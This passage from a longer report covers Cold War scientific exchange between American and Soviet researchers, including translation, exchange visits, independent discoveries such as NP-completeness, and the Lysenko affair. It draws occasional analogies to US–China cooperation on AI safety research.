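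Translations from Western into communist languages rose about fourfold relative to Western Europe, while translations between communist languages fell by two thirds. The total number of books did not rise, so publishers were not just printing more of everything. Translations of books less than fifteen years old also rose sharply, so publishers were not only catching up on old titles. Abramitzky and Sin also followed 178 books that Western critics had judged especially influential. Fewer than 40 of them appeared in any communist country from 1980 to 1988, and 80 did from 1989 to 1996.

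The average hides large differences between regions:

| Region | Change in translations from Western languages, relative to Western Europe |
|---|---|
| Baltic states | up 760% |
| Soviet satellites such as Poland and Hungary | up 290% |
| Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Moldova | up 54%, not statistically significant |

The Baltic states had lived under the same Soviet censorship as Russia, yet their translations rose far more. Abramitzky and Sin take this as a sign that the Baltic countries had wanted Western books more all along. Political reform also went further there, so demand is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the small rise in Russia suggests that removing a barrier does little if few people want what it blocked.

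The fourfold rise in translations is limited evidence about science, because more than half of the translations were literature and only 4% were in the natural and exact sciences. Religious books, which communist governments had severely restricted, showed the largest increases. Exact science changed least, because those governments had already translated a good deal of it, considering it politically harmless and necessary for Soviet power. Within the exact sciences, translations in mathematics rose less than those in biology.

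Censorship seems to have depended on how threatening a subject was to the regime. If a future split followed the same pattern, a method for finding faults in computer code would cross the divide more easily than a study of how AI models answer political questions. Translated books are a slow and incomplete measure of how ideas spread, however, because they rarely contain the newest ideas and can't convey tacit knowledge. Some people could also read the originals before any translation existed.

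### Translation and the rise of English

Gordin argues in *Scientific Babel* (2015) that the translation programmes made English the sensible choice for scientists who were neither American nor Soviet, even those who cared mostly about Soviet research. Publishers translated whole Soviet journals into English but few American papers into Russian, so a chemist in India or China could follow both countries' work by learning English but not by learning Russian. Physics Today reports that English-language papers made up about half of the scientific literature in 1960 and 90% in 2005.

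Gordin doesn't claim that translation did this alone. He also gives a lot of weight to the reaction after Nazism against German, which had been the leading language of science. *After Babel*, a review of the book in First Things, quotes his view that this backlash was "more powerful than any intrinsic linguistic advantage to English", and notes that President Lyndon Johnson made promoting English a major policy of several federal programmes. The size of American science after the war must have mattered as well. Gordin's argument is logically convincing but hard to test, because there is no comparable period in which Soviet journals went untranslated.

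If he is right, programmes meant to help Americans read foreign work also reduced their need to learn foreign languages. Few Americans read Chinese, so a government testing standard in that language poses much the same problem for them as a Soviet journal did in 1948. They now have far better translation software, but Gordin (2023), in *The Inevitability of Translation in Scientific Communication*, expects it to struggle with newly coined scientific terms.

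## How did scientists keep meeting through the crises of the Cold War?

Scientists had to travel to question the author of a translated paper, inspect the equipment or watch someone take the measurements, and neither government let them travel freely. They kept meeting through a series of agreements that both governments had signed and that scientists gradually learned to use.

### From a shared experiment to shared research

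The International Geophysical Year, a program of worldwide observations in 1957–58, was the first large opening for contact between American and Soviet scientists. *A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021), a dissertation based on archives and interviews in both countries, finds that little joint fieldwork followed. Geophysicists from the two countries met to divide up the observations and then returned home.

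The Lacy–Zarubin agreement of January 1958 helped science by leaving the U.S. and Soviet academies to work out visits between themselves. Its clauses on culture, by contrast, were detailed enough to name individual performers. According to the National Academies' *U.S.–Soviet Scientific Cooperation in the Age of Confrontation*, the Soviet side asked for the science clause. Washington cared more about culture and information, and often held back approval of technical visits to win Soviet consent to cultural ones.

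In July 1959 Detlev Bronk, president of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, and Alexander Nesmeyanov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, signed the first agreement directly between the two academies. Each side would send the same number of people, in fields both had approved, and the hosts would pay. The academies signed ten more two-year agreements by 1979.

Doel's figure of hundreds of visits a year must include much travel outside the academies' quotas. The Soviet academy's records, which Amramina examined, show only 28 people travelling under the agreements for 1968–69:

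| Contact in 1968–69 | Soviets to the United States | Americans to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Academy exchanges, sciences | 11 | 12 |
| Academy exchanges, humanities | 3 | 2 |
| International congresses | 133 | 723 |
| National conferences, lectures and research | 137 | 217 |
| Academy guests and scientific tourists | 99 | 162 |

About two thirds of the Americans outside the quotas went to international congresses, which last a few days. Quota visits could last months, so they were much better for passing on tacit knowledge.

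The environmental agreement of May 1972 extended cooperation from visits to joint research. American and Soviet working groups shared data, instruments, ships and field stations. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, who sat on the White House's environmental council, added earthquake prediction to the agreement after the seismologist Frank Press reported on Soviet work in the field. Most of the American agencies concerned learned of the addition only when the agreement was ready to sign.

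### Arranging a visit

Before 1958, a scientist needed several separate approvals for a single meeting. The exchange kept these approvals but put them into a regular order.

1. The scientist found a counterpart by searching Soviet journals or, from 1963, a reference book on members of the Soviet academy. The scientist then wrote a proposal naming the people and institutes to visit.
2. The American academy picked candidates for each place in the quota, such as a one-month lecture tour or a longer research stay, and sent Moscow the list with a description of each person's work.
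3. The Soviet academy consulted its institutes and returned the list with some names struck out, not always with a reason. The Americans proposed replacements. They treated Soviet lists in the same way.
4. Each government decided whether to issue a visa and which places the visitor could see. Both countries closed large areas to the other's citizens.
5. An academy official in Moscow went through the schedule with the visitor on arrival, and could still refuse a particular institute.

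Rejection was fairly rare, at roughly 5 to 10% of applications by Amramina's estimate, but delay could keep applicants from going just as effectively. Philip Raup, an agricultural economist at the University of Minnesota, applied to go in 1962–63 under the parallel exchange for the humanities and social sciences. Approval took so long, and was for so short a stay, that he declined. The Soviet academy turned down his next application because it could not arrange visits to the institutes he wanted to see. He went in 1968.

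Visits often fell through on the American side because of visas. In 1961 the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who planned to attend conferences on semiconductors, carbon and low-temperature technology, in retaliation for Soviet limits on where Americans could go. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission blocked a Soviet graduate student because the Soviet Union had blocked American students in the same field. Soviet visits could also fall through for domestic reasons. One delegation already had its visas, tickets and hotel rooms when the authorities in Moscow cancelled the trip because too few of its members belonged to the Communist Party.

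Experienced visitors learned to prepare for refusals. John Anderson, an aerospace engineer who spent nine months in the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, had looked up the experts in his field before he left. He asked to add the Moscow Aviation Institute to his schedule, but his hosts said no. Months later, when another institute could not receive him, his hosts offered him the Aviation Institute instead. He called it his "most cordial and most fruitful" visit.

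### Topics the governments refused

Some research was harmless in itself but would have taken place somewhere sensitive. In 1959 the US Public Health Service proposed cold-climate research, which would have brought Americans close to Soviet missile sites and radar stations in the far north. The American geologist Wallace Atwood, quoted by Doel, reported that "the Soviets froze up like permafrost," and the topic stayed off the list.

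Objections to joint research concerned its location more than its subject. Becker Medical Library records that H. Leroy Scharon, an earth scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, joined a Soviet expedition to Antarctica in November 1967 and worked with it for sixteen months. But in 1970, a plan by the Soviet geophysicist Valeriya Troitskaya to measure disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field jointly with the University of Alaska failed, although the Soviet academy, the university and the American academy all backed it. One of the stations was in the same part of the Soviet north as a nuclear test site, and another was at an American military base. Amramina blames the Soviet academy's foreign relations department, which she describes as an outpost of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

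Americans also stopped projects. A joint high-energy physics experiment at an accelerator near Chicago fell through because the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the site, objected that others had negotiated it without its knowledge.

The 1972 agreement loosened some of these restrictions. Soviet officials were still rejecting polar projects that year, including those on birds and volcanoes, but Arctic research was on the approved list by the end of the year. The agreement also let visitors enter areas that had been closed, including Alaska. AI safety research could face similar restrictions if it required access to a computing centre that also served the military, even if the research question was harmless.

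### What visitors could settle

British physicists achieved the best-known success of this kind of contact. Physicists had been able to discuss fusion, the process that powers the sun, fairly openly since the late 1950s, when the American, British and Soviet governments declassified most of their research on it. In 1968 Soviet scientists announced that they had heated the gas in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot gas with magnetic fields, to about ten million degrees. That was far hotter than comparable Western machines had managed, and many Western physicists did not believe it. The Soviet team had inferred the temperature partly from the gas's total pressure, and a small number of very fast electrons could have skewed that figure.

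Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, invited a team from Britain's Culham laboratory to check the Soviet claim that a tokamak had heated gas to about ten million degrees. In 1969 the British physicists brought their own laser to Moscow and shone it through the gas. Electrons scatter the light, and faster electrons spread its wavelengths more, so the spread gives their temperature directly. The measurements confirmed the Soviet figure, and the British and Soviet physicists published the result together in *Nature* that November. Within about a year Princeton had converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and laboratories elsewhere were building their own.

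In earthquake prediction, by contrast, visits cast doubt on a Soviet claim. Small earthquakes send out pressure waves and slower shear waves. In the Garm district of Tajikistan, Soviet seismologists reported that the ratio of the two speeds dropped some weeks before a large earthquake and recovered just before it. The change had supposedly begun three months before the 1966 Tashkent earthquake. American seismologists were excited, and two of them, Peter Molnar and Rob Wesson, went to Garm in 1973 and 1974. Amramina quotes a later history by the seismologist Susan Hough, who concludes from those visits that the Soviet team had not been dishonest but had set rules that made it "all too easy to fool themselves". Attempts at prediction elsewhere also failed, and most American seismologists gave up on it.

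In both cases, a journal article had left foreigners unsure what to believe, so they visited to find out. If a Chinese laboratory announced that it had eliminated deception in its models, American researchers might have similar doubts. They could test an open-weight model at home, but otherwise they would need an invitation, as the British did.

The collaboration at Garm continued after the failure there, until the end of the 1980s. Soviet seismologists had run the same instruments in the same way for decades, and the Americans brought more precise ones. Press also recalled learning techniques of "computer learning and prediction" from the mathematician Izrail Gelfand, whom he met through a Soviet co-author. Some of the seismologists later used these contacts to show that each country could detect the other's nuclear tests.

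Doel also credits American–Soviet partnerships with helping to create space plasma physics, the study of electrically charged gas in space. The American Charles Kennel and the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev worked together at an international institute in Trieste, Italy, and in 1967 published a theory of how shock waves form in a gas so thin that its particles hardly ever collide. One such shock forms where the stream of particles from the sun runs into the Earth's magnetic field.

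The tsunami work was closest in its effect to a safety finding. Joint expeditions in 1975 and 1978 measured long ocean waves from a Soviet research ship near the Kuril Islands, and the project connected two Soviet stations and a data centre to the Pacific warning system. The American tsunami researcher Eddie Bernard had gone to Novosibirsk to run Soviet data through his computer model. In 2015 he and a colleague wrote that data from one Russian and three American buoys had produced an accurate forecast for American coasts of the 2011 Japanese tsunami. The buoys were much newer than the 1970s project, so the project deserves only some of the credit for that forecast.

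### The charge of a one-way street

Members of Congress and journalists repeatedly complained that Americans supplied knowledge through the exchanges and got nothing back. In a 1966 article in the magazine *The Reporter*, George Bailey wrote that the Soviets sent natural scientists to collect American research, while about 90% of the Americans who went to the Soviet Union were humanities scholars, whom the Soviets then kept out of the archives.

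The academies' records don't match this account. In 1963, 23 Americans travelled under the science exchange and 10 under the humanities exchange, compared with 22 and 7 Soviets. Bailey's percentage may be more accurate for other programmes, such as student exchanges. Bailey also alleged that the KGB had tried to recruit most American visitors. Amramina found no trip report in either American archive that supports this, but the evidence is limited because such incidents could go unreported. Anthony Tromba, a mathematician she interviewed, met a young woman on a Moscow bus in 1969 and was later offered blueprints of secret aircraft. He told the American embassy but never reported it to the academy.

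In 1977 a panel of the American academy, drawing on surveys of more than 100 participants, acknowledged that Americans had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned from them. The panel still judged the programme worthwhile because it kept Americans informed about Soviet science and brought Soviet scientists into the international community. The panel expected the balance to become more equal, and it worried little about leaks of sensitive technology because most of the work was basic research.

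By the early 1980s the Defense Department was pressing the point harder, and a second panel examined it in 1982. The panel found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it useful to the military, but that universities and open scientific contact accounted for an insignificant part. It also found that the Soviet government had sometimes asked exchange visitors to gather information outside their agreed subjects. The panel thought tighter controls would slow American research, and it preferred that the United States stay ahead by working faster.

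The academy ran the exchange, so its panels were not neutral, but the National Academies report that more than 25 evaluations in the 1970s and early 1980s, including some by government departments and Congress, reached broadly similar conclusions. Leakage was minimal, mostly because there was little cooperation in militarily important fields. The United States gained most where Soviet research was strong, as in mathematics and theoretical physics. It would be harder to defend AI exchanges on these grounds, because the same basic research can improve both civilian and military systems.

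### Afghanistan, Sakharov and a night in jail

The moral objection did not depend on who gained. David Apirion, a microbiologist at Washington University, spent a month in the Soviet Union around the time of the Afghan invasion. He openly visited people the authorities had refused to let emigrate, and raised their cases at the start of a lecture in Kyiv. The authorities jailed him for a night. He concluded that Soviet science served secrecy and control and had little of value to offer, and asked, "Should we sacrifice our principles and dignity to the Moloch of scientific progress?" He never took part again.

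Many American scientists were also angry about the treatment of Andrei Sakharov, whom the Soviet government had banished to Gorky for his political protests. In February 1980 the American academy suspended joint seminars and workshops for six months, and then kept extending the ban until 1985. But it let scientists decide according to their own conscience whether to make individual visits, and these continued. It also exempted new talks on arms control.

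Defenders of the exchanges replied that a boycott would punish innocent Soviet scientists, and that only contact could change anything. That spring, a group of American climate researchers led by John Imbrie of Brown University had to decide whether to attend a July meeting in Siberia, during the Moscow Olympics, which the United States was boycotting. Imbrie asked his colleagues for their views. One refused as "a matter of principles", while another wanted to "avoid sinking into a cold war situation again". Officials advised reducing contacts without ending them, and the State Department unofficially offered the scientists a way out.

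Four of them went. They complained of dirty hotel rooms, lost luggage and a drunken boat crew. Their leader thought little of Soviet fieldwork, but he badly wanted the Soviet records of ancient pollen and glaciers. On the day the Games opened, the two sides agreed on a timetable for a joint set of books on climate and environment during and since the last ice age. The books came out in 1983 and 1984, and scientists in both countries could read them in their own language.

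The suspension of seminars did not free Sakharov, who remained in Gorky until Mikhail Gorbachev released him in 1986. It also reduced the academy's influence. By 1985 its council had concluded that contact with the Soviet academy had declined so much that appeals on behalf of persecuted scientists had little hope of success, and it restored the full programme. In 1988 the Soviet academy's president publicly admitted that many scientists had suffered. Contact may have helped bring about that admission, but Gorbachev's reforms probably did far more.

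### Why participants remember the 1980s so fondly

Oddly, many American participants call the 1980s a golden age, despite these quarrels and a decline in official cooperation. Exchanges between the academies fell from 167 person-months in each direction in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s, after the National Science Foundation cut the budget. Russell Train, the former American co-chair of the environmental agreement, considered it "essentially moribund" by the middle of the decade.

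Doel's explanation is that two decades of effort had given scientists working procedures, colleagues they trusted and informal ways around official obstacles by 1980. Early visitors wrote candid reports, which the academy passed on to those who went next. One couple's 24-page account of fourteen months in Moscow and Leningrad amounted to a survival manual. Soviet scientists knew which rules they could quietly ignore and whom to call for help.

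When visits by prominent scientists stopped, organisers also kept contact going out of sight by sending what the seismologist Shamita Das remembers as the "lowest-level people". Das had based her doctoral thesis partly on papers by the Soviet theorist Boris Kostrov, using computers to extend his work. She made fourteen trips to work with him between 1980 and 1990 and became fluent in Russian. Her visa clearance once needed the signature of the American Secretary of State.

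Fond memories are selective evidence, though, because people such as Apirion, who left in disgust, did not go on to have a golden decade. Amramina interviewed 23 American participants but only 11 Russians. Several of those Russians had found the work stressful, and others were reluctant to talk. Gorbachev's opening to the West also helped in the later 1980s, but Das's work with Kostrov and the Siberian meeting both predate his reforms, so Doel's explanation probably accounts for part of the difference. The most striking joint project came in August 1991, when a Soviet satellite carrying an American instrument for mapping the ozone layer took off from a once-secret launch site, four days before the attempted coup in Moscow.

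### The break with Russian science after 2022

Russian and American scientists kept working together through the 1990s. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 strained the relationship, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 largely ended it. Ganguli and MacGarvie list the measures that followed. The European Union suspended cooperation with Russian public research bodies, stopped paying them and barred new contracts. The US government issued guidance to end federally funded projects with institutes linked to the Russian government. The world congress of mathematicians, due to meet in St Petersburg that July, moved online. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, decided in June 2022 to end its agreements with Russia and stopped cooperating with Russian institutes on 30 November 2024.

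The arguments were much the same as in 1980, but this time those who wanted to cut ties prevailed. Doel writes that Russian scientists have lost their place at international forums, their names have disappeared from papers they helped write, and it is hard to find American scientists willing to start new projects with them. She suggests that Americans now have less to lose by cutting ties, because global networks supply data they once had to get from Soviet colleagues.

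Scientific exchange also had less dedicated support in 2022 than during the Cold War. In 1980 the American academy could suspend seminars and let individual visits continue, because the exchange had its own agreements, staff and budget. That programme closed in 2009, and by 2022 much of the collaboration depended on ordinary grants and shared facilities, which governments and laboratories could withdraw. American and Chinese AI researchers are in a similar position, since apart from a few unofficial dialogues they meet mainly through ordinary conferences, jobs and joint papers.

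Russian scientists still collaborate with foreigners. About a quarter of Russian publications in 2023 had a co-author abroad. A growing share of those co-authors are in China and India, and a shrinking share are in the United States and Germany.

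## What diverged and what was discovered twice?

Mathematicians need little equipment, so Soviet and American ones could have worked together by letter, but Borjas and Doran found that before 1990, a negligible share of papers from American institutions had a coauthor at a Soviet one. Some coauthors hid their collaboration. Victor Kac defected in 1977 and kept publishing with his old adviser, who had stayed in the Soviet Union. They signed as Gatti and Viniberghi because a joint paper under their own names would have needed special permission from the Soviet authorities.

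### How far mathematics drifted apart

Borjas and Doran compared the fields in which Soviet and American mathematicians published from 1984 to 1989. They used the field that editors assign to each paper in *Mathematical Reviews*, an American Mathematical Society database. Overall, there were about 0.33 Soviet papers for each American one, but the ratio was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

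The two most common fields in Soviet papers were partial and ordinary differential equations, which describe how quantities change. Together they made up 17.8% of papers. In American papers, the top two were statistics and operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, with a combined 15.6%. But quantum theory ranked third in both countries, with similar shares.

Borjas and Doran attribute most of the difference to where a few gifted people happened to teach. Andrei Kolmogorov began producing major results in probability in the 1930s and drew talented students to Moscow State University for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, opened a new branch of geometry, and the fields around his work were still unusually strong in the Soviet Union in the 1980s. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard similarly strengthened the American study of manifolds,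 which are curved spaces of any number of dimensions. Soviet weaknesses also lasted. An American panel reported in 1961 that the Soviet Union had never produced significant work in algebraic geometry, and the country still produced little work in the field in the 1980s.

Money and politics mattered too. The Soviet Union spent less on subjects that needed equipment, so it fell behind in computer science. Lawrence Shepp, a Bell Labs mathematician who had known Soviet colleagues since 1964, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous there because it involved a lot of massaging of sensitive data.

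Isolation probably preserved these differences more than it created them. Schools form around great teachers in open countries too, and Borjas and Doran do not compare the Soviet Union with one such as France. But if students had moved freely between Moscow and Princeton, some would have carried their teachers' subjects with them.

### Who gained when the barrier fell

Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that researchers in the Soviet Union had already studied such questions at length. Diaconis told the *New York Times* that this opened up "a whole new world" to him.

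Borjas and Doran estimate that 1,051 of about 12,200 active Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse. Of these, 336 settled in the United States and 122 in Israel, but none in China. Those who went to the United States had published about 18 papers each from 1978 to 1991, compared with 8 for those who stayed.

Borjas and Doran tested whether these arrivals most benefited American mathematicians in the fields where the Soviets were strong. They measured how closely the mix of fields in each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix, and grouped the Americans by how close the match was. They used each group's publication record before 1992 to predict how much it would publish from 1992 to 1999, then compared the predictions with actual output.

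| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans closest to Soviet fields | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter furthest from Soviet fields | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés in the United States | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans whose work was closest to Soviet fields published about a fifth less than predicted. Total output, including the émigrés' papers, was 2% below the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. In a longer comparison, up to 2008, the total was slightly above the prediction, again by an amount that could be due to chance.

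The likely cause is competition for jobs and journal space. Full-time faculty in American doctorate-granting mathematics departments grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 over four years in the early 1990s. Younger rivals of the émigrés were the most likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré did not suffer the same drop in highly cited work, though they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

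Soviet ideas may have had value despite these results. When the number of posts is almost fixed, good ideas can change what mathematicians work on without raising the number of papers. Borjas and Doran also measured quality by counting citations and found a small gain that could have been due to chance.

### What isolation had withheld

Citations are a better measure of whether Americans used Soviet work. After 1990, the share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Their citations to Soviet papers published before 1990 also rose, to about 40% above the earlier trend. Émigrés at American universities may have contributed to both increases by citing their own earlier papers.

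Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, ruled out that explanation in a study of several sciences. She excluded émigrés' self-citations and all citing papers with a Russian co-author. She then paired 1,224 Soviet-era papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with papers by scientists who stayed in Russia, matching them on field, year of publication, number of authors and earlier American citations.

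After an author emigrated, their paper received about 0.03 more American citations a year than a matched paper by a colleague who stayed behind, or one extra citation a year for every 33 papers. The effect was small, but the papers were already about eleven years old on average. It began about two years after the move and faded within a few more. It was largest in the life sciences. In mathematics, the émigrés' papers did no better than the matched ones.

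*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) examines team size in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010, excluding every paper with a Soviet author. When a large body of new knowledge becomes available, no one can master all of it, so researchers specialise and need partners. The average team grew from 1.34 authors before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards in the three fields where the Soviets had been strongest, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the three where they had been weakest.

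After 1990, teams in the Soviet-strong fields grew about 8% more than teams in other fields, adjusting for differences between fields and years. The gap in team size had been stable for the previous twenty years. Authors in the Soviet-strong fields also began to cite more Soviet work and publish on a narrower range of topics.

Competition for jobs could also have encouraged people to team up, so Agrawal and colleagues looked separately at journals local to Japan, where hardly any émigrés settled, and found the same pattern. The result is less secure than it looks, because it loses statistical significance when all 33 fields are ranked by Soviet strength instead of split into two groups. The gap also took about eight years after 1990 to become significant.

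Together, the three studies suggest that isolation had kept American mathematicians from ideas they wanted, even though many of the papers were available in translation. In mathematics, the ideas spread without their authors having to move, since citations rose no more for émigrés' papers than for others, and teams grew in Japan too. Visits, letters and telephone calls may have been enough. In the life sciences, having the author in the country seems to have helped, perhaps because laboratory work involves more tacit knowledge. None of the studies found a clear rise in the total number of papers, so a split in AI research could do real harm without visibly changing publication counts.

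### The same theorem in Toronto and Moscow

Isolation also led each side to rediscover things the other already knew. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. As Borjas and Doran recount, Soviet rockets had found the belt in 1959, and American readers could have learned of it from translated journals in 1960 and 1961.

Computer scientists made a far more important discovery twice, about problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula built from n statements can be made true by choosing true or false for each statement. Any particular choice is easy to check, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2ⁿ possibilities, which is about a million billion for 50 statements. Soviet mathematicians called this kind of exhaustive search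 *perebor* and had argued since the 1950s over whether it was unavoidable.

In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved that the formula problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can turn any such problem into a formula problem, also in polynomial time, so a fast method for solving formulas would give a fast method for solving all the others.

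Computer scientists now call problems with this property NP-complete. In 1972 the American Richard Karp showed that many familiar problems have it. Nobody has yet found a polynomial-time method for any of them, or proved that none exists.

Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, describes the Soviet side, much of which he witnessed. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, presented similar results at seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. Levin visited Trakhtenbrot's institute in Novosibirsk in April 1972, and a colleague telephoned Trakhtenbrot to say the work was "a turning point". Levin submitted his paper that June, and it appeared in 1973.

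Cook's and Karp's papers reached the Soviet Union no earlier than 1973. In March of that year, the audience at a Soviet conference on complexity theory still knew nothing of them.

Levin's work took longer to become known in the West. His paper was two pages long and gave no proofs, and Trakhtenbrot considered the English translation awkward and misleading. The Soviet authorities had also denied Levin his doctorate on political grounds. He emigrated to the United States in 1978, and Trakhtenbrot moved to Israel in 1980. Trakhtenbrot wrote his survey partly because Western scientists were still unsure in 1984 what Levin had done and when. Johnson (2012), in a short history of the subject, credits Cook and Levin with introducing the concept independently.

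Levin also proved something that Cook and Karp had not, that every search problem whose answers are easy to check has a method that is as fast as possible, apart from a constant factor and a small added term. One such method switches among all possible programs, giving shorter ones more time, and checks each answer they produce. If some program solves the problem quickly, this method will too, only a fixed number of times more slowly. That number can be enormous, so the method is of little practical use.

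Trakhtenbrot thought readers overlooked this theorem because the rest of the paper impressed them so much. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) calls the theorem "one further gem". Levin had not described his method in the paper, and Trakhtenbrot's colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned of the method. Another Soviet researcher, Sazonov, worked out his own version and published it in 1980, so the idea was discovered twice within one country.

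By the 1980s American computer scientists were paying closer attention to Soviet work. In *The Levin Translation* (Computational Complexity, 2024), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student he once found his adviser and several Russian students and postdocs translating a paper word by word. Alexander Razborov, a young Moscow mathematician, had mailed it to them, and they hoped it might settle whether fast methods exist for NP-complete problems. It did not, but they were able to study it because Razborov had sent it and some of them could read Russian.

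### A theory of learning that took fifteen years to arrive

In the 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow asked when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones. This is a basic question about any program that learns from data. If the program can choose from a large enough family of rules, one of them may fit the examples by luck.

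They measured the size of a family by counting the ways in which its rules can sort n points into "yes" and "no". Consider rules that say "yes" to every number above some threshold. Ten points on a line can be sorted in 1,024 ways in all, but a threshold can produce only 11 of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called on this count, m(n), to bound the risk of being misled:

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 4 · m(2n) · e^(−ε²n/8)

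The gap is the difference between a rule's error rate on n examples and its true error rate, and the largest gap is the worst one in the whole family of rules. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that m(n), the largest number of ways the family can label n examples, either equals 2ⁿ for every n or grows no faster than a fixed power of n. In the second case, the exponential term in their bound eventually shrinks faster than m(n) grows, so the risk of a large gap falls towards zero. The result assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

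The largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way is now called its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For the threshold rules it is 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher one "no".

The two men announced the result in 1968 and published it in full in 1971, both times in Soviet journals that had English editions. American probabilists, including Richard Dudley at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were building on it by 1978. But Leslie Valiant of Harvard did not use it in *A Theory of the Learnable*, the 1984 paper that launched the study of learning in American theoretical computer science.

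In 1986, fifteen years after the full paper, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth made the connection by showing that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension determines how many examples a program needs in Valiant's setting. Vapnik moved to Bell Labs in New Jersey around 1990, where he and colleagues developed support vector machines, which became a standard method of machine learning.

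Neither language nor secrecy can explain most of this delay, since the work was in English and some Americans were using it. The gap was as much between probability theory and computer science as between two countries. Part of the theory was also discovered more than once. In 1972 Norbert Sauer in Canada and Saharon Shelah in Israel each published essentially the same bound on m(n) while working on different questions.

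### Genetics under Lysenko

Politics inside a country can also keep good work from being accepted. Trakhtenbrot writes that Sergei Yablonski, who in 1959 claimed to have proved that exhaustive search was unavoidable, later gained considerable power over Soviet mathematical research. One of Trakhtenbrot's colleagues waited many years for his doctorate because he did not share some of Yablonski's scientific preferences.

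In biology the consequences were much worse. Soviet genetics was among the strongest in the world in the 1920s, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller worked in Leningrad and Moscow from 1933 to 1937. Soviet biologists knew Western findings well. But the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the idea of genes and claimed that plants could pass on traits they had acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick improvements in harvests and had Stalin's support.

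The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities stopped teaching genetics, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Lysenko lost his official protection only after Khrushchev's fall in 1964.

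Zhores Medvedev, the biochemist whom Garfield later consulted about Soviet citations, wrote a history of the affair. It circulated privately in the Soviet Union before an American publisher released it in 1969.

The findings had already reached the Soviet Union, so better translation or more visits would not have solved this problem. Soviet biologists who accepted them risked their careers and sometimes their lives. Mathematicians and physicists, whose work the state considered harmless or useful, faced less of this pressure. A government could resist an AI safety finding in a similar but milder way if it showed that a model the government had promoted as a national achievement was unsafe.

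### Is duplication a waste?

The simplest argument against duplication is that it takes time and talent away from new work. Diaconis spent twenty years without help that was available in Moscow, and NASA announced a discovery that Soviet scientists had already published.

Those who defend independent work reply that separate groups come up with different ideas. There is some evidence for this in the history of complexity theory. Levin's proof went further than Cook's in one direction, and Karp's list of problems went further than Levin's in another. In 1969 the Soviet mathematician Dekhtiar studied programs that can query an imaginary black box, and proved that exhaustive search is unavoidable for some boxes. In 1975 the Americans Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay published this result explicitly, along with a proof that exhaustive search can be avoided for other boxes. The two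 results show that many standard techniques cannot settle whether fast methods exist. Trakhtenbrot, whose conjecture Dekhtiar had proved, writes that he took the black-box version to be the true problem, so he had no reason to look for boxes that make exhaustive search avoidable.

But scientists also make the same discovery independently when no closed border separates them. Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 each found that the complexity of a text can be measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and Solomonoff and Chaitin were both Americans. Sauer and Shelah, who independently proved the same lemma, were not separated by the Iron Curtain either. An open scientific world still produces plenty of rival approaches, and makes them easier to compare.

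Independent discovery is also a useful check, since two groups are less likely to make the same mistake. This matters less for a mathematical theorem, which others can verify from the proof, than for an experimental result. The check only works once the groups learn of each other's results, so until 1973 neither Cook nor the Soviet seminars could use the other's work to check their own.

The harm from duplicating research also depends on how long a finding can wait. Duplication would be least wasteful in basic theory, where delay matters little. It would be most dangerous for accident reports, because warnings about AI models go out of date and the other side might learn of a hazard only by having a similar accident.

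Research on emergent misalignment is a better example of a useful check. Hu and colleagues in Shanghai did not have to discover the effect themselves, so they could focus on finding out how far it extended.

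## What does cutting off exchange cost research?

It is hard to measure how much isolation harmed Cold War science, because there was no period of free exchange just before it to compare with. Soviet science had already become more isolated in the 1930s, and contact then grew and shrank gradually for decades. If Soviet physicists produced less in some year, the cause might have been isolation or a shortage of computers. The opening after 1991 was sudden, but it brought mass emigration, so studies of mathematicians can't easily separate the effect of new ideas from that of more competition for jobs.

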